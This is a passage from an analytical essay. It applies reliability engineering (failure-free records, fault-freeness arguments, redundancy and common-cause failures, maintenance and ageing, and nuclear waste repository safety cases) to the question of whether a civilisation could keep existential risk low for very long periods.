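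Whether particular safeguards last would be better evidence. Pessimists should become less confident if dangers that some people want to keep, such as engineered pathogens or large nuclear arsenals, fall by a factor of ten or more and stay low through several decades of new technology. Optimists should become less confident if such reductions are repeatedly reversed. An outbreak of smallpox made from synthetic DNA would be strong evidence for the pessimists, even if doctors contained it within weeks.

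## Whether a very low failure rate can ever be demonstrated

Engineers, too, often have to judge how likely something is to fail when it has never failed. The best-known standard, from civil aviation, requires that a failure that would destroy an airliner happen less than once in a billion hours of flight. A civilisation with that hourly failure rate would face a risk of about 1 in 1,100 per century and have about a 1-in-6,400 chance of lasting a million years. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, it would need a rate nearly 13,000 times lower. Testing can't confirm even the aviation figure, although engineers can run many copies of a machine and replace any that fail.

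### What a failure-free record shows

If a system fails at a constant rate λ, its chance of running for a time T without failure, e^(−λT), drops to 5% when λT is about 3. Someone who has seen no failure in time T can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about

3/T.

The 3.7% a year that 81 years without nuclear war rules out is 3 divided by 81. Lower rates take much longer to show:

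| Rate to show with 95% confidence | Failure-free time needed |
|---|---|
| 1% per century | 30,000 years |
| 1 in 1 billion per hour | 340,000 years |
| 1 in 10,000 per century | 3 million years |
| 1 in 1 million per century | 300 million years |
| 7 in 100 million per century | 4.3 billion years |

The last of these times is nearly the age of the Earth. Better statistical methods can't shorten the wait much, because the record shows only that no failure has happened yet.

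Engineers can shorten a test by running many copies of a system at once. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, cited in Strigini (2021), calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without killing anyone to show that they kill only about one person per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would cover that distance in 12.5 years. To demonstrate the aviation standard, a thousand aircraft would have to fly without a break for 340 years. Humanity has only one civilisation to observe, so it cannot shorten the wait in this way.

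### Starting with little knowledge

The 3/T rule limits the failure rate but doesn't give the chance that a system will go on working. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that chance for the software on which aircraft and reactors had come to depend. They imagined an observer who knows nothing about the failure rate and treats every rate as equally likely. After a failure-free time t₀, the observer should put the chance of running for a further time t without failure at

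t₀/(t₀ + t).

The chance of another failure-free period as long as the last is therefore one half, so the observer must see a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of a billion more.

By this formula, having survived natural dangers for 200,000 years would give humanity a one-in-six chance of surviving them for another million. The fossil record of mass extinctions suggested a chance of about 97%. The estimates differ because the imaginary observer knows nothing about asteroids and volcanoes.

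Littlewood and Strigini admit that complete ignorance is an unrealistic starting point, so they also consider observers who held prior beliefs about the software. In one of their examples, software has run for 1,000 hours without failure, and an observer concludes that it has an even chance of lasting a million more. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have given it a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before the test began. The test added only four percentage points to the observer's confidence.

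A developer's track record is one possible source of evidence, but it is usually short. If all n systems built by some method have met the standard, and the observer began with no opinion of the method, the next system has an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of meeting the standard. After ten successes, the next system still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short.

Butler and Finelli of NASA examined several supposed ways around the problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy of the software would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure, and even 10,000 copies running together would take an average of 114 years to produce one.

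Finding and fixing bugs does not help enough. In an earlier experiment, removing six bugs from a program cut its chance of failing on any one input to less than 0.1%. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend and found that 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program met the target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years (the match with the figure from the 3/T rule is a coincidence). For five other programs, the equivalent time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The bugs that cause failures most often show up first, so each later one takes longer to find and fixing it helps less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

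Butler and Finelli also considered running three separately written programs and taking a majority vote. The calculated failure rate is then extremely low, but only if the programs fail independently, and confirming that they do would take as long as testing the whole system.

### How aviation claims one in a billion

The aviation industry reaches its figure by argument. For parts that wear out, engineers measure ordinary failure rates and calculate the chance that several parts fail together. If three channels each fail once in 1,000 hours, and the failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Designers also follow rules, such as that no single fault may cause a crash, and check the design for exceptions. They base each new model on one with a long service history and change as little as they can.

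Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, so engineers have no worn parts whose failure rates they could measure. The American requirement of one in a billion that Littlewood and Strigini quote excluded software faults. Developers instead follow a standard called DO-178. According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014), its current version has 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for software at the lowest of four levels. An early version said that it set no numerical target because existing methods did not "yield results in which confidence can be placed" to the necessary level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes almost the same words from a later version.

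Littlewood and Strigini complained that regulators were demanding a very low failure rate and then, because nobody could prove it, accepting weaker evidence. The Airbus A320, an early airliner that depended on computers to fly, is an example. *Design for Validation* reports that the head of avionics at the British Civil Aviation Authority, which certified the aircraft, admitted that the authority could not fully verify the software.

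The A320 has since given its makers good reason for confidence. By 2014, aircraft of its family had made more than 62 million flights. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, knew of no critical failure in the Airbus flight-control systems that used separately designed channels. But even if none of those 62 million flights had such a failure, the 3/T rule would only show that the rate is below about 1 in 21 million per flight. At two hours a flight, that upper limit is more than twenty times the standard of one in a billion per hour. The system may be much safer than this, but even one of the longest records in engineering is too short to show it.

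### Claims and records

Some claims of very low failure rates have turned out to be badly wrong. After the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million, compared with 39% on the engineers' estimate. The engineers therefore had a fairly good idea of the risk, but that risk was large enough to show up within 135 flights.

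Predictions for nuclear reactors have done better. A 1975 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so about one meltdown would be expected at that rate. There have been three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which damaged five cores. At the predicted rate, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 8%. The comparison is rough, because the study examined American reactors and Chernobyl's was a very different Soviet design. The predicted rate was probably several times too low, a much smaller error than the managers' factor of a thousand or more.

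Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the model had made only about half a million flights. That crash rate is more than a thousand times the rate of one in a billion hours. In both crashes, software pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading of the wing's angle to the airflow. Boeing's mistake was to assume that pilots would correct the fault within seconds, not to miscalculate a failure rate. Because of that assumption, it didn't class the failure as catastrophic, so the strictest requirement never applied.

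There had been a warning in 2008, when software on an Airbus A330 near Australia caused an accident by mishandling false readings of the same angle. Littlewood and Rushby noted in 2012 that this software had no separately designed backup, and that the handling of sensor data could be a weak point in otherwise well-protected systems.

The shuttle and the 737 MAX show that experts can review a very low estimate of the failure rate and accept it until accidents prove it wrong, but after an existential catastrophe no one would be left to correct the estimate. Both cases are famous because they went wrong, so they don't show how large the typical error is.

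### Systems that may be perfect

A system with no faults will never fail through a fault, and people can have good reason to believe a system has no faults without measuring its failure rate. Littlewood and Rushby developed this idea from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main computer system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody claimed that it was free of faults. It was allowed to fail at most once in every 1,000 times the reactor needed it. A hard-wired backup, which can also shut the reactor down, is so much simpler that engineers might reasonably think it has no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a system *possibly perfect*.

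If both systems had ordinary failure rates, multiplying the rates would be a mistake, because a situation that defeats one is more likely to defeat the other. But Littlewood and Rushby prove that the chance of both failing together is no higher than

p_A × p_B,

where p_A is the chance that the main system fails when needed and p_B is the chance that the backup is imperfect. The backup either has a fault or doesn't, whatever situation arises, so a situation that is hard for the main system doesn't make a fault in the backup more likely. With p_A at 1 in 1,000 and p_B at 1 in 100, the joint risk is at most 1 in 100,000. Sizewell B needed 1 in 10 million, which by this method would require only a 1-in-10,000 chance that the backup was imperfect. That is a lot of confidence to have in any design.

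The idea is more useful for a system that must last a very long time. Rushby and colleagues write the chance of surviving n uses as

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n,

where p is the chance that the system has no fault and q is the chance that a faulty one fails on any given use. The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the total never falls below p. If regulators are 99% confident that an aircraft's software has no dangerous fault, they can be at least 99% confident that no aircraft of that type will ever crash because of one. Rushby and colleagues suggest that this is how certification really works. On their account, meeting the 71 objectives gives people confidence that there are no faults, without telling them a failure rate.

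The value of q is still unknown, so *conservative Bayesian inference* assumes the worst. An assessor states only beliefs backed by good evidence, such as the value of p. The method then fills in the rest in whatever way makes future failure most likely. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives general solutions. If p is the only stated belief, the worst case is a single value of q, low enough for a fault to have stayed hidden so far but high enough to cause failures later.

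Their formula gives these minimum chances of further failure-free operation, for a system that has never failed:

| Belief before the record began | As long again | 10 times as long | 1,000 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of no fault | 48% | 16% | 10% |
| 50% chance of no fault | 83% | 60% | 50% |
| 90% chance of no fault | 97% | 93% | 90% |
| 99% chance of no fault | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99% |

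For comparison, Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer would put the three chances at 50%, 9% and 0.1%.

A single failure disproves the belief that a system has no faults. Salako and Muhammad show that after any failure, the system's guaranteed chance of survival falls towards zero as the time it must run grows. In one of their examples, an assessor who starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely needs 4,602 successes to be 99% sure that software will handle its next 46 tasks. With their conservative method, which starts from a partial version of the same beliefs, the assessor needs between 39,000 and 47,000.

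Allowing for the possibility that a system has no faults also helps when successive tests may not be independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that a long run of successes can reduce an assessor's confidence in a low failure rate, because it starts to look like one result repeated many times. This doesn't happen if the assessor allows that the system might be free of faults. Years without nuclear war are similarly correlated, since most of the weapons and governments in one year are still there in the next.

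### Why a civilisation offers less evidence

A civilisation can have a good chance of surviving for a limited period even if some risk remains. Someone who was 90% confident that the risk had permanently fallen to 1 in a billion per century could put humanity's chance of lasting a billion years at about 89%. But that confidence would need evidence, and the kinds of evidence engineers use are hard to obtain for a whole civilisation.

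Littlewood and Rushby would want a formal specification that captures everything that matters, a proof that the system meets it, and tests without failures. These requirements suit a small device with one job. Even then, the proof applies to a description of the device, and that description may leave out something about the world. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no case where proofs had done so yet. Nobody has tried to write a specification for a civilisation that would rule out every way it could end.

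Experience with similar systems is another source of confidence, and *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* develops a method for using it. By the (n + 1)/(n + 2) rule, 98 earlier systems without a fault would justify 99% confidence that the next will have none. With no earlier systems, the rule gives one half, which only reflects the initial assumption of ignorance. Humanity is in this position because it has no earlier technological civilisation whose whole history it could study.

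A civilisation also keeps changing, which can make its past safety a poor guide to its future safety. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) considers the same problem for driverless cars, which developers keep updating and sending to new places. Safe driving before an update is good evidence about driving afterwards only if there is reason to believe that the update did not make the car less safe. A society that keeps inventing things would need a similar reason to believe that each invention that might be dangerous had not made it less safe, and would also have to keep its existing safeguards from decaying.

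The record of near misses may also be hard to interpret. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) covers cases where assessors are unsure what kinds of failure have occurred. In an example with two failures, the most pessimistic reading of the record leaves them with no confidence, however many successes they have seen. Historians disagree about how close several nuclear crises came to war, so a cautious assessor of nuclear risk would face the same problem.

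Aviation avoids some of these difficulties by extending its claims in stages. Test pilots might make 1,000 flights in a new aircraft, while the fleet may eventually make between 100 million and a billion. Rushby and colleagues point out that regulators initially need confidence in only perhaps six months of flying by a small fleet, not in every flight the aircraft will ever make. Those six months then add to the evidence for the next six, with a larger fleet. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes a similar approach for driverless cars.

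MacAskill's lock-in escape velocity resembles staged growth, since each period of security gives a civilisation time to arrange a longer one. Staged growth is reasonable for aircraft because an early failure destroys one aircraft, and the lessons from it can save the rest. After two 737 MAX crashes, for example, aviation authorities grounded the plane and Boeing changed the software. But a civilisation that suffers an existential catastrophe in an early stage has no later stage in which to use what it learned.

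### Evidence that would settle the question

No record of survival can show within a useful time that the risk is below one in a million per century. Evidence about how far to trust claims of perfection is easier to get. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) regretted that nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false. The 3/T rule also works here if T is the number of systems instead of time. If 300 systems ran for their whole working lives without violating a proved property, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 such proofs fail in practice. With 30,000 systems, the figure would be 1 in 10,000. If one in ten such proofs failed, a claim of near-perfect safety for something as complicated as a civilisation would deserve very little trust.

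Discovering other civilisations that had lasted for millions of years would show directly that low risk is possible, but not how often civilisations achieve it, because those that had died out would be harder to detect.

The best hope of demonstrating a very low failure rate may be to divide the problem into safeguards simple enough to analyse and test, such as a lock that stops DNA synthesisers from making known dangerous viruses. Engineers could build thousands of copies of each safeguard, invite people to try to break them, and count the failures. However, if each of twenty safeguards has an independent 99% chance of being perfect, the chance that all of them are perfect is only 82%. Someone would also have to show that the safeguards together cover every serious danger, and testing them can't reveal a danger that nobody has thought to include.

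## Whether copies and error correction protect against shared failures

Safeguards don't have to be perfect if several of them do the same job, which engineers call redundancy, and they rarely fail together. Redundancy is especially useful for things that people can copy, such as stored information or settlements, because one surviving copy can replace all the others. In practice, though, copies often fail together. The standard calculation makes a handful of copies look safe for a billion years by assuming that they fail independently.

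### How few copies it would take

Suppose that each copy has a chance p of perishing in any period, independently of the others, and that people replace lost copies from the survivors before the next period begins. The chance that all n copies perish in the same period is p^n. If p is 1%, that is 1 in 10,000 for two copies and 1 in 10 billion for five. If each period lasts a century, the chance of losing all five copies within a billion years is 0.1%.

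A fixed number of copies leaves a constant risk, however, so all of them will eventually perish together. To have any chance of lasting forever, the number of copies must keep growing. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, show that it can grow extremely slowly. If there are N(t) copies in period t, the risk in that period is p^N(t), and the chance of lasting forever is above zero if these risks have a finite sum. Let N(t) be the logarithm of t to some base a. Then

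p^(log_a t) = t^(−k), where k = ln(1/p)/ln(a).

The sum of t^(−k) over all periods is finite only when k is above 1, so the base a must be smaller than 1/p. If p is 1%, any base below 100 works. With base 10, k is 2 and the risk falls as 1/t².

Copies come in whole numbers, so people might start with two, add a third in period 1,000, a fourth in period 10,000, and so on. They would have six copies after a million periods and nine after a billion. The chance of lasting forever would then be about 90%, with most of the risk in the first thousand periods.

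Copying also helps when the risk to each copy is falling, but too slowly. If each of two independent copies faces a risk of 1/(n + 1) in century n, the chance that both perish in that century is 1/(n + 1)², which falls fast enough to leave some chance of lasting forever.

Some dependence between copies does little harm. Sandberg and Armstrong consider a population of M copies in which a fraction r always share the same fate and the rest are independent. This population is as safe as 1 + (1 − r)M independent copies, so if half the copies share a fate, sixteen copies are as safe as nine independent ones.

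Extra copies can't reduce a danger that strikes all of them at once, so any such danger that doesn't shrink towards zero sets a risk floor. Sandberg and Armstrong expect these shared dangers to be the limit in practice. One possible source is the system that maintains the copies, which might fail to notice a loss or replace a good copy with a damaged one. They suggest running several independent maintenance systems, with others to repair them, but a flaw in the overall design could still affect every part.

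### Correcting errors

A damaged copy may look as good as a sound one, so one remedy is to compare several copies and go by the majority. If each of three copies independently has a 1% chance of showing the wrong digit, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 times. With five copies, it is wrong about once in 100,000. Voting is less powerful than simple backup, which needs only one sound copy, but backup works only if people can tell which copy is sound.

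Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* relies on more efficient methods to preserve an institution's goals. The noisy-channel theorem in information theory implies that people can make the chance of error in a long stored message as small as they like while increasing the storage by only a modest constant factor.

Computation is harder to protect than storage because an error in one step can spoil all the later ones. In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable computer from unreliable parts. In the simplest version, several pieces of hardware perform each step, and their most common answer becomes the input to the next. The chance that this answer is wrong falls exponentially as the amount of hardware grows, so a computation with w steps needs hardware in proportion to log w, and the total work grows like w log w. If each additional set of hardware makes errors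 ten times rarer, a computation a thousand times as long needs only three more sets to be equally reliable.

These methods all require errors to be largely independent. Finnveden and colleagues think this is a reasonable assumption for small hardware faults but not for larger events, such as a meteor strike that damages the whole computer. Copies in distant places would survive a local event like that, but they could still be lost to a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate destruction. Error correction also preserves any mistake in the original, so a perfect copy of a constitution with a fatal loophole will still have that loophole a million years later.

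### A small share of common failures

A *common-cause failure* is one event or flaw that disables several supposedly independent safeguards together. The simplest way to allow for it is the beta-factor model. This model assumes that a common cause disables every component in the group at once, according to *Beta Factor Model*, a help page from the software maker PTC. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat say the model has become the usual choice because IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, covers it.

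Let Q be the chance that any one safeguard fails, and let β be the share of its failures that come from a common cause. The chance that all n safeguards fail together is approximately

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)^n.

The second term shrinks rapidly as people add safeguards, but the first doesn't change. For safeguards that each fail 1% of the time, the chance that all of them fail together is:

| Number of safeguards | No failures shared | 1 in a million shared | 1% shared | 10% shared |
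|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 990,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 99 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 10^20 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If five safeguards each have a 1% chance of failing per century, and 1% of failures are shared by all of them, they are a million times more likely to fail together than if their failures were independent. Adding five more safeguards with the same shared failures would make no noticeable difference. An even chance of going a billion years without all of them failing together requires that no more than about 7 in a million failures are shared.

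The model somewhat overstates the chance that a large number of safeguards will all fail together, because a real common cause may spare a few of them. A fire that destroys three neighbouring archives might not reach a fourth in another country. More detailed models allow for this, but they need data on how often a single cause disables two safeguards, three, and so on, and such data are usually scarce for the worst events.

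### Programs written separately

Every copy of a program has the same mistakes, so engineers have tried taking a majority vote among programs that separate teams wrote from one specification. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently.

Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million randomly generated cases and compared their answers with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six never failed, and the other 21 were each right more than 99% of the time.

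But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post about the experiment and a recent repeat, calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. On two occasions, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found were in more than one program, and programs from both universities shared failures.

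People who work separately can still find the same parts of a problem difficult, and the mistakes these students shared were natural ones. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles. This is true in theory but can fail when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

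Voting would still have helped. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that a single program failed on about 700 of the million cases on average, while a vote among three would have failed on about 37, a reduction by a factor of about 19. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on about one case, a reduction by a factor of more than 600.

Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs, and did not claim that separate versions were useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

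*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 23 AI models in place of students, using three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the first 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Votes among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, whereas independent failures would have brought it below one.

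Many of the AI systems made the same mistake in geometry. When asked to find the smallest circle that contained three points, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. In 87 of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different coding agents, both programs failed on exactly the same cases. Changing the company, model or language helped little when each system misunderstood the problem in the same way.

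### Keeping data for a century

Digital archives face a problem closer to the one *AGI and Lock-in* describes. Rosenthal (2010), in *Keeping Bits Safe*, asks what it would take to keep a petabyte of data (8 × 10^15 bits) for a century with an even chance that every bit survives. If bits flip at random, like atoms decaying, each must have a half-life of about 8 × 10^17 years, which is about 60 million times the age of the universe.

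No buyer could check this in advance. Suppose someone filled a thousand such archives and read all the data back a year later. If the archives were only just good enough, about seven bits would have flipped (Rosenthal says five), which is so few that the result could easily be due to luck. Rosenthal estimates that the test would cost ten times as much as the archive itself, and it would measure only random decay.

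Manufacturers base some of their reliability claims on models. One company said that its storage system would run for an average of 2.4 million years before losing data. Rosenthal objects that such models assume that failures are independent and software has no bugs, and that they leave out threats such as sabotage. When researchers at CERN wrote large files to a range of professional storage systems, about one byte in a billion was permanently corrupted within six months. To keep a petabyte for a century, the systems would have to be at least a billion times better.

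Copies could provide a billionfold improvement in reliability if corruption struck them independently. At the corruption rate CERN found, three copies checked and repaired twice a year would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of losing any byte in a century, provided the checks could tell good data from bad. An archive's survival therefore depends almost entirely on the causes that damage all its copies together.

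*Requirements for Digital Preservation Systems* (Rosenthal, Robertson and colleagues, 2005) lists many such causes. A bug can damage every copy that runs the same software, and an operator with access to all the copies can delete them by mistake or on purpose. An archive can also run out of money, lose its parent organisation, or end up with files that no program can read. These threats can trigger one another. Operators make more mistakes while dealing with a flood or a broken machine, and hardware faults put software into conditions nobody has tested.

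The petabyte example is unusually demanding, because a civilisation could lose many bits and recover. A one-gigabyte description of an institution's goals would need a half-life only a millionth as long. But a smaller file is no safer from a hacker or a government that decides to destroy every copy.

### Making failures less alike

Keeping copies far apart is the most reliable protection against local disasters, since a flood in London won't reach an archive in Sydney. Distance does much less against anything that travels over a network. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that computer worms can very quickly infect almost every machine with the same weakness. Disconnecting the copies would stop a worm from spreading between them, but it would also stop them from repairing each other. An attacker who can pass off a corrupted file as the correct one may get the repair system to spread it.

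Making copies different from one another guards against flaws they would otherwise share. LOCKSS, a digital preservation system that Rosenthal and colleagues built at Stanford, keeps between 6 and more than 80 copies of an item. Each participating library owns and runs its own copy, so no single password or budget cut can destroy them all. Diversity is expensive, though, and in 2005 the team knew of no working archive that used different software for different copies to guard against shared weaknesses. Rosenthal adds that spending more on copies makes the money more likely to run out.

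People can also stagger changes across copies. If an archive replaces the software on one of its ten copies each year, a flaw that is discovered within three years will damage at most three or four of them, but one that stays hidden for twenty years will reach all ten. Staggering therefore protects well against flaws that people notice quickly and hardly at all against those that take decades to notice, which matter more over thousands of years.

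Knight and Leveson observe that hardware designers build in diversity deliberately, by looking for ways in which one cause could disable several parts and then changing the design. The nuclear industry does this systematically. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) groups components that are likely to fail together because they have the same purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. This approach is probably the best of the remedies because it targets the particular cause, but it works only for causes that someone thinks of.

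### What a civilisation would still share

Even if a civilisation had many copies of everything, the copies could all share a single design. If every settlement grew its food from the same few crops or ran on the same AI system, one disease or hidden fault could affect all of them. Uniformity is cheaper, and control by a single institution would also encourage it.

Different designs can still depend on the same doctrine. If every government believed a technology was safe because the same experts said so, ten separate safety agencies would approve it, for much the same reason that separate programmers made the same mistake about angles. Free criticism and rival schools of thought would help, but an institution guarding its values might not allow them.

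An intelligent adversary is more dangerous than an accident because it would look for whatever weakness the safeguards share. The beta factor is then no longer a fixed property of the system. Losing four of five copies doesn't make an accident more likely to destroy the fifth, but an attacker who has destroyed four will look for the last one. The Digital Preservation Coalition warns archives about ransomware, which locks data until the victim pays. Unlike a business, which can rebuild its services after an attack, an archive that has lost every copy has nothing to restore.

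Redundancy can also increase risk. It protects people when a disaster requires every copy to fail, but many existential dangers require only one failure. If ten laboratories each had a 1% chance of releasing a pathogen able to kill everyone, the combined risk would be nearly 10%, and adding laboratories would raise it further.

### What evidence would be enough

To show that shared failures are rare, people would have to observe many individual failures and count how many had a common cause. The 3/T rule applies too, with T as the number of failures. Showing that fewer than 7 in a million failures are shared would take about 430,000 failures, none of them shared. A single civilisation with five safeguards that each have a 1% chance of failing per century would see one failure every 2,000 years on average, so it would have to wait almost a billion years to observe that many.

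Data from many similar systems would shorten the wait. Archives, power stations and data centres regularly have ordinary failures, and their operators could publish how often one cause disabled several safeguards. The early evidence is discouraging, since the NRC finds in its reviews of safety lapses at nuclear plants that an increased chance of common-cause failure often adds substantially to the risk. Without data, nobody can simply assume that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that the arguments for independence are too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

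Better experiments on diversity would help too. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures in their study to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, while Knight and Leveson thought their own specification was not to blame. According to The Shape of Code, there is no known published study that tests how much a common specification contributes. Researchers could give each team a specification written by different people and see whether coincident failures fell to the number expected if failures were independent. If they stayed several times higher, that would be a strong reason not to estimate the chance of human institutions failing together by multiplying their failure rates either.

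The most useful evidence on whether copies protect against an adversary would come from attacks. Skilled teams could try to destroy or corrupt every copy in a large archive, using bribery as well as hacking, for a large reward. If they failed year after year against many different archives, we could have some confidence that copies protect against human attackers of similar ability. Their failure would be much weaker evidence about a far more capable attacker.

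## Whether protection can be maintained for thousands of years

Keeping copies of something protects it only while people replace the lost ones, and most other safeguards need upkeep too. Stockpiled vaccines expire, detectors corrode, and the people who understand them retire. A safeguard that works today could therefore fail within decades even if no new danger appears.

### Ageing and renewal

Most products fail often when new, rarely in middle life and often again in old age, a pattern engineers call the bathtub curve. The early failure rate usually drops within weeks or months, according to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute NIST. The rate then stays roughly constant for most of the product's life, until materials begin to wear out.

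Engineers often describe ageing with the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of lasting to age t is

S(t) = exp(−(t/L)^m).

L is the age by which about 63% of units have failed. The failure rate falls with age if m is below 1 and rises if m is above 1. In an example from NIST, car fuel pumps have an m of 1.5 and an L of 8,000 hours. At 800 hours of use a year, about 30% fail within five years.

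Suppose a flood barrier's lifetime follows a Weibull distribution with a shape parameter (m) of 3, which means its risk of failure rises with age, and a scale parameter (L) of 100 years. If nobody replaces it, it has a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a 1 in 3,000 chance of lasting two. Regular replacement stops the risk from building up with age. Carpenters have rebuilt the wooden shrine at Ise in Japan about every twenty years since 690, so its timbers never get very old.

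But every replacement is another chance to make a mistake. *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1* traces early failures to causes such as poor workmanship, poor quality control and too little running-in, and any new part can bring these back. If each replacement has a chance q of a fatal mistake, and people replace the barrier every T years, the risk per year is about

[q + (T/L)^m]/T.

With q at 1 in 1,000, the best interval between replacements is about eight years, and the risk is then 1.9% per century. The barrier has about a 15% chance of protecting people without a break for 10,000 years. Making each replacement a thousand times more reliable would lower the risk only about a hundredfold, because the best interval would then be much shorter. Parts that last ten times as long would lower the risk tenfold.

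Reliability Analytics' *Bathtub Curve* describes the overall failure rate of a complex system as roughly constant once people replace parts as they fail, because the parts wear out at different times. Replacement therefore stops the risk from rising but doesn't eliminate it, and the remaining risk depends on how well people do the work. Maintaining protection for ten thousand years would take more than 300 generations of staff. Civil wars stopped the rebuilding of the Ise shrine for over a century in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. The tradition recovered, but a civilisation might not survive a gap that long in its defences.

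### How to argue for a million years of safety

Nuclear waste repositories are meant to provide protection that never needs renewing. Homeland Security Newswire's *America’s Nuclear Waste Impasse* distinguishes storage, which keeps waste under management, from disposal, which aims to isolate it without indefinite management. Repositories are among the few engineered systems whose builders must make formal safety claims about the next 10,000 to a million years.

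Finland and Sweden use the same design for burying spent nuclear fuel, which Swedish engineers developed. Workers seal the fuel in canisters with a cast-iron core for strength and five centimetres of copper to resist corrosion. They place the canisters more than 400 metres down in bedrock and surround them with bentonite, a clay that swells when wet. According to NS Energy's *Spent Nuclear Fuel*, the clay limits the flow of groundwater to the canister and protects it if the rock moves. If radioactive material still escapes, the rock should slow its movement to the surface.

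One event can cause more than one of these barriers to fail. Meltwater from a future ice sheet might wash away some of the clay, and corrosive substances in the groundwater would then reach the copper faster.

To build a safety case, analysts first list everything that might affect the repository, from microbes to earthquakes, and discard whatever is harmless or too unlikely. They combine the rest into scenarios and model slow processes in each, such as corrosion and the movement of water. They run the models many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, then weight the resulting radiation doses by their probability. They also look for natural evidence, such as the thin copper plates that have survived in mudstone in Devon for more than 170 million years, although nobody knows how many other plates dissolved.

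The American rules for Yucca Mountain in Nevada show how much such a case has to assume. They limit the radiation dose to a person living nearby to 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years and 100 millirem a year after that, up to a million years. (Natural sources give the average American about 300 millirem a year.) Analysts may ignore any event with less than a 1-in-100-million chance of happening in a year, so they had to include a volcanic intrusion into the repository, which has a chance of about 1 in 60 million a year.

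An event just below that cutoff has about a 1% chance of happening within a million years. This is reasonable when the harm is extra radiation for a few people. If the event would end humanity, the same cutoff would allow a risk about 14 times higher than the one that gives humanity an even chance of lasting a billion years.

Under the rules, analysts also must not predict how society or technology will change. They must assume that people nearby will live as the area's residents do now, and that a driller will one day bore through a corroded container without noticing. This convention is sensible for a repository, since nobody can forecast how people will live in 500,000 years and human behaviour is a side issue. But a safety case for a whole civilisation would most need to cover changes in society and technology, because human behaviour is the main source of existential risk.

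### Three repositories in 2026

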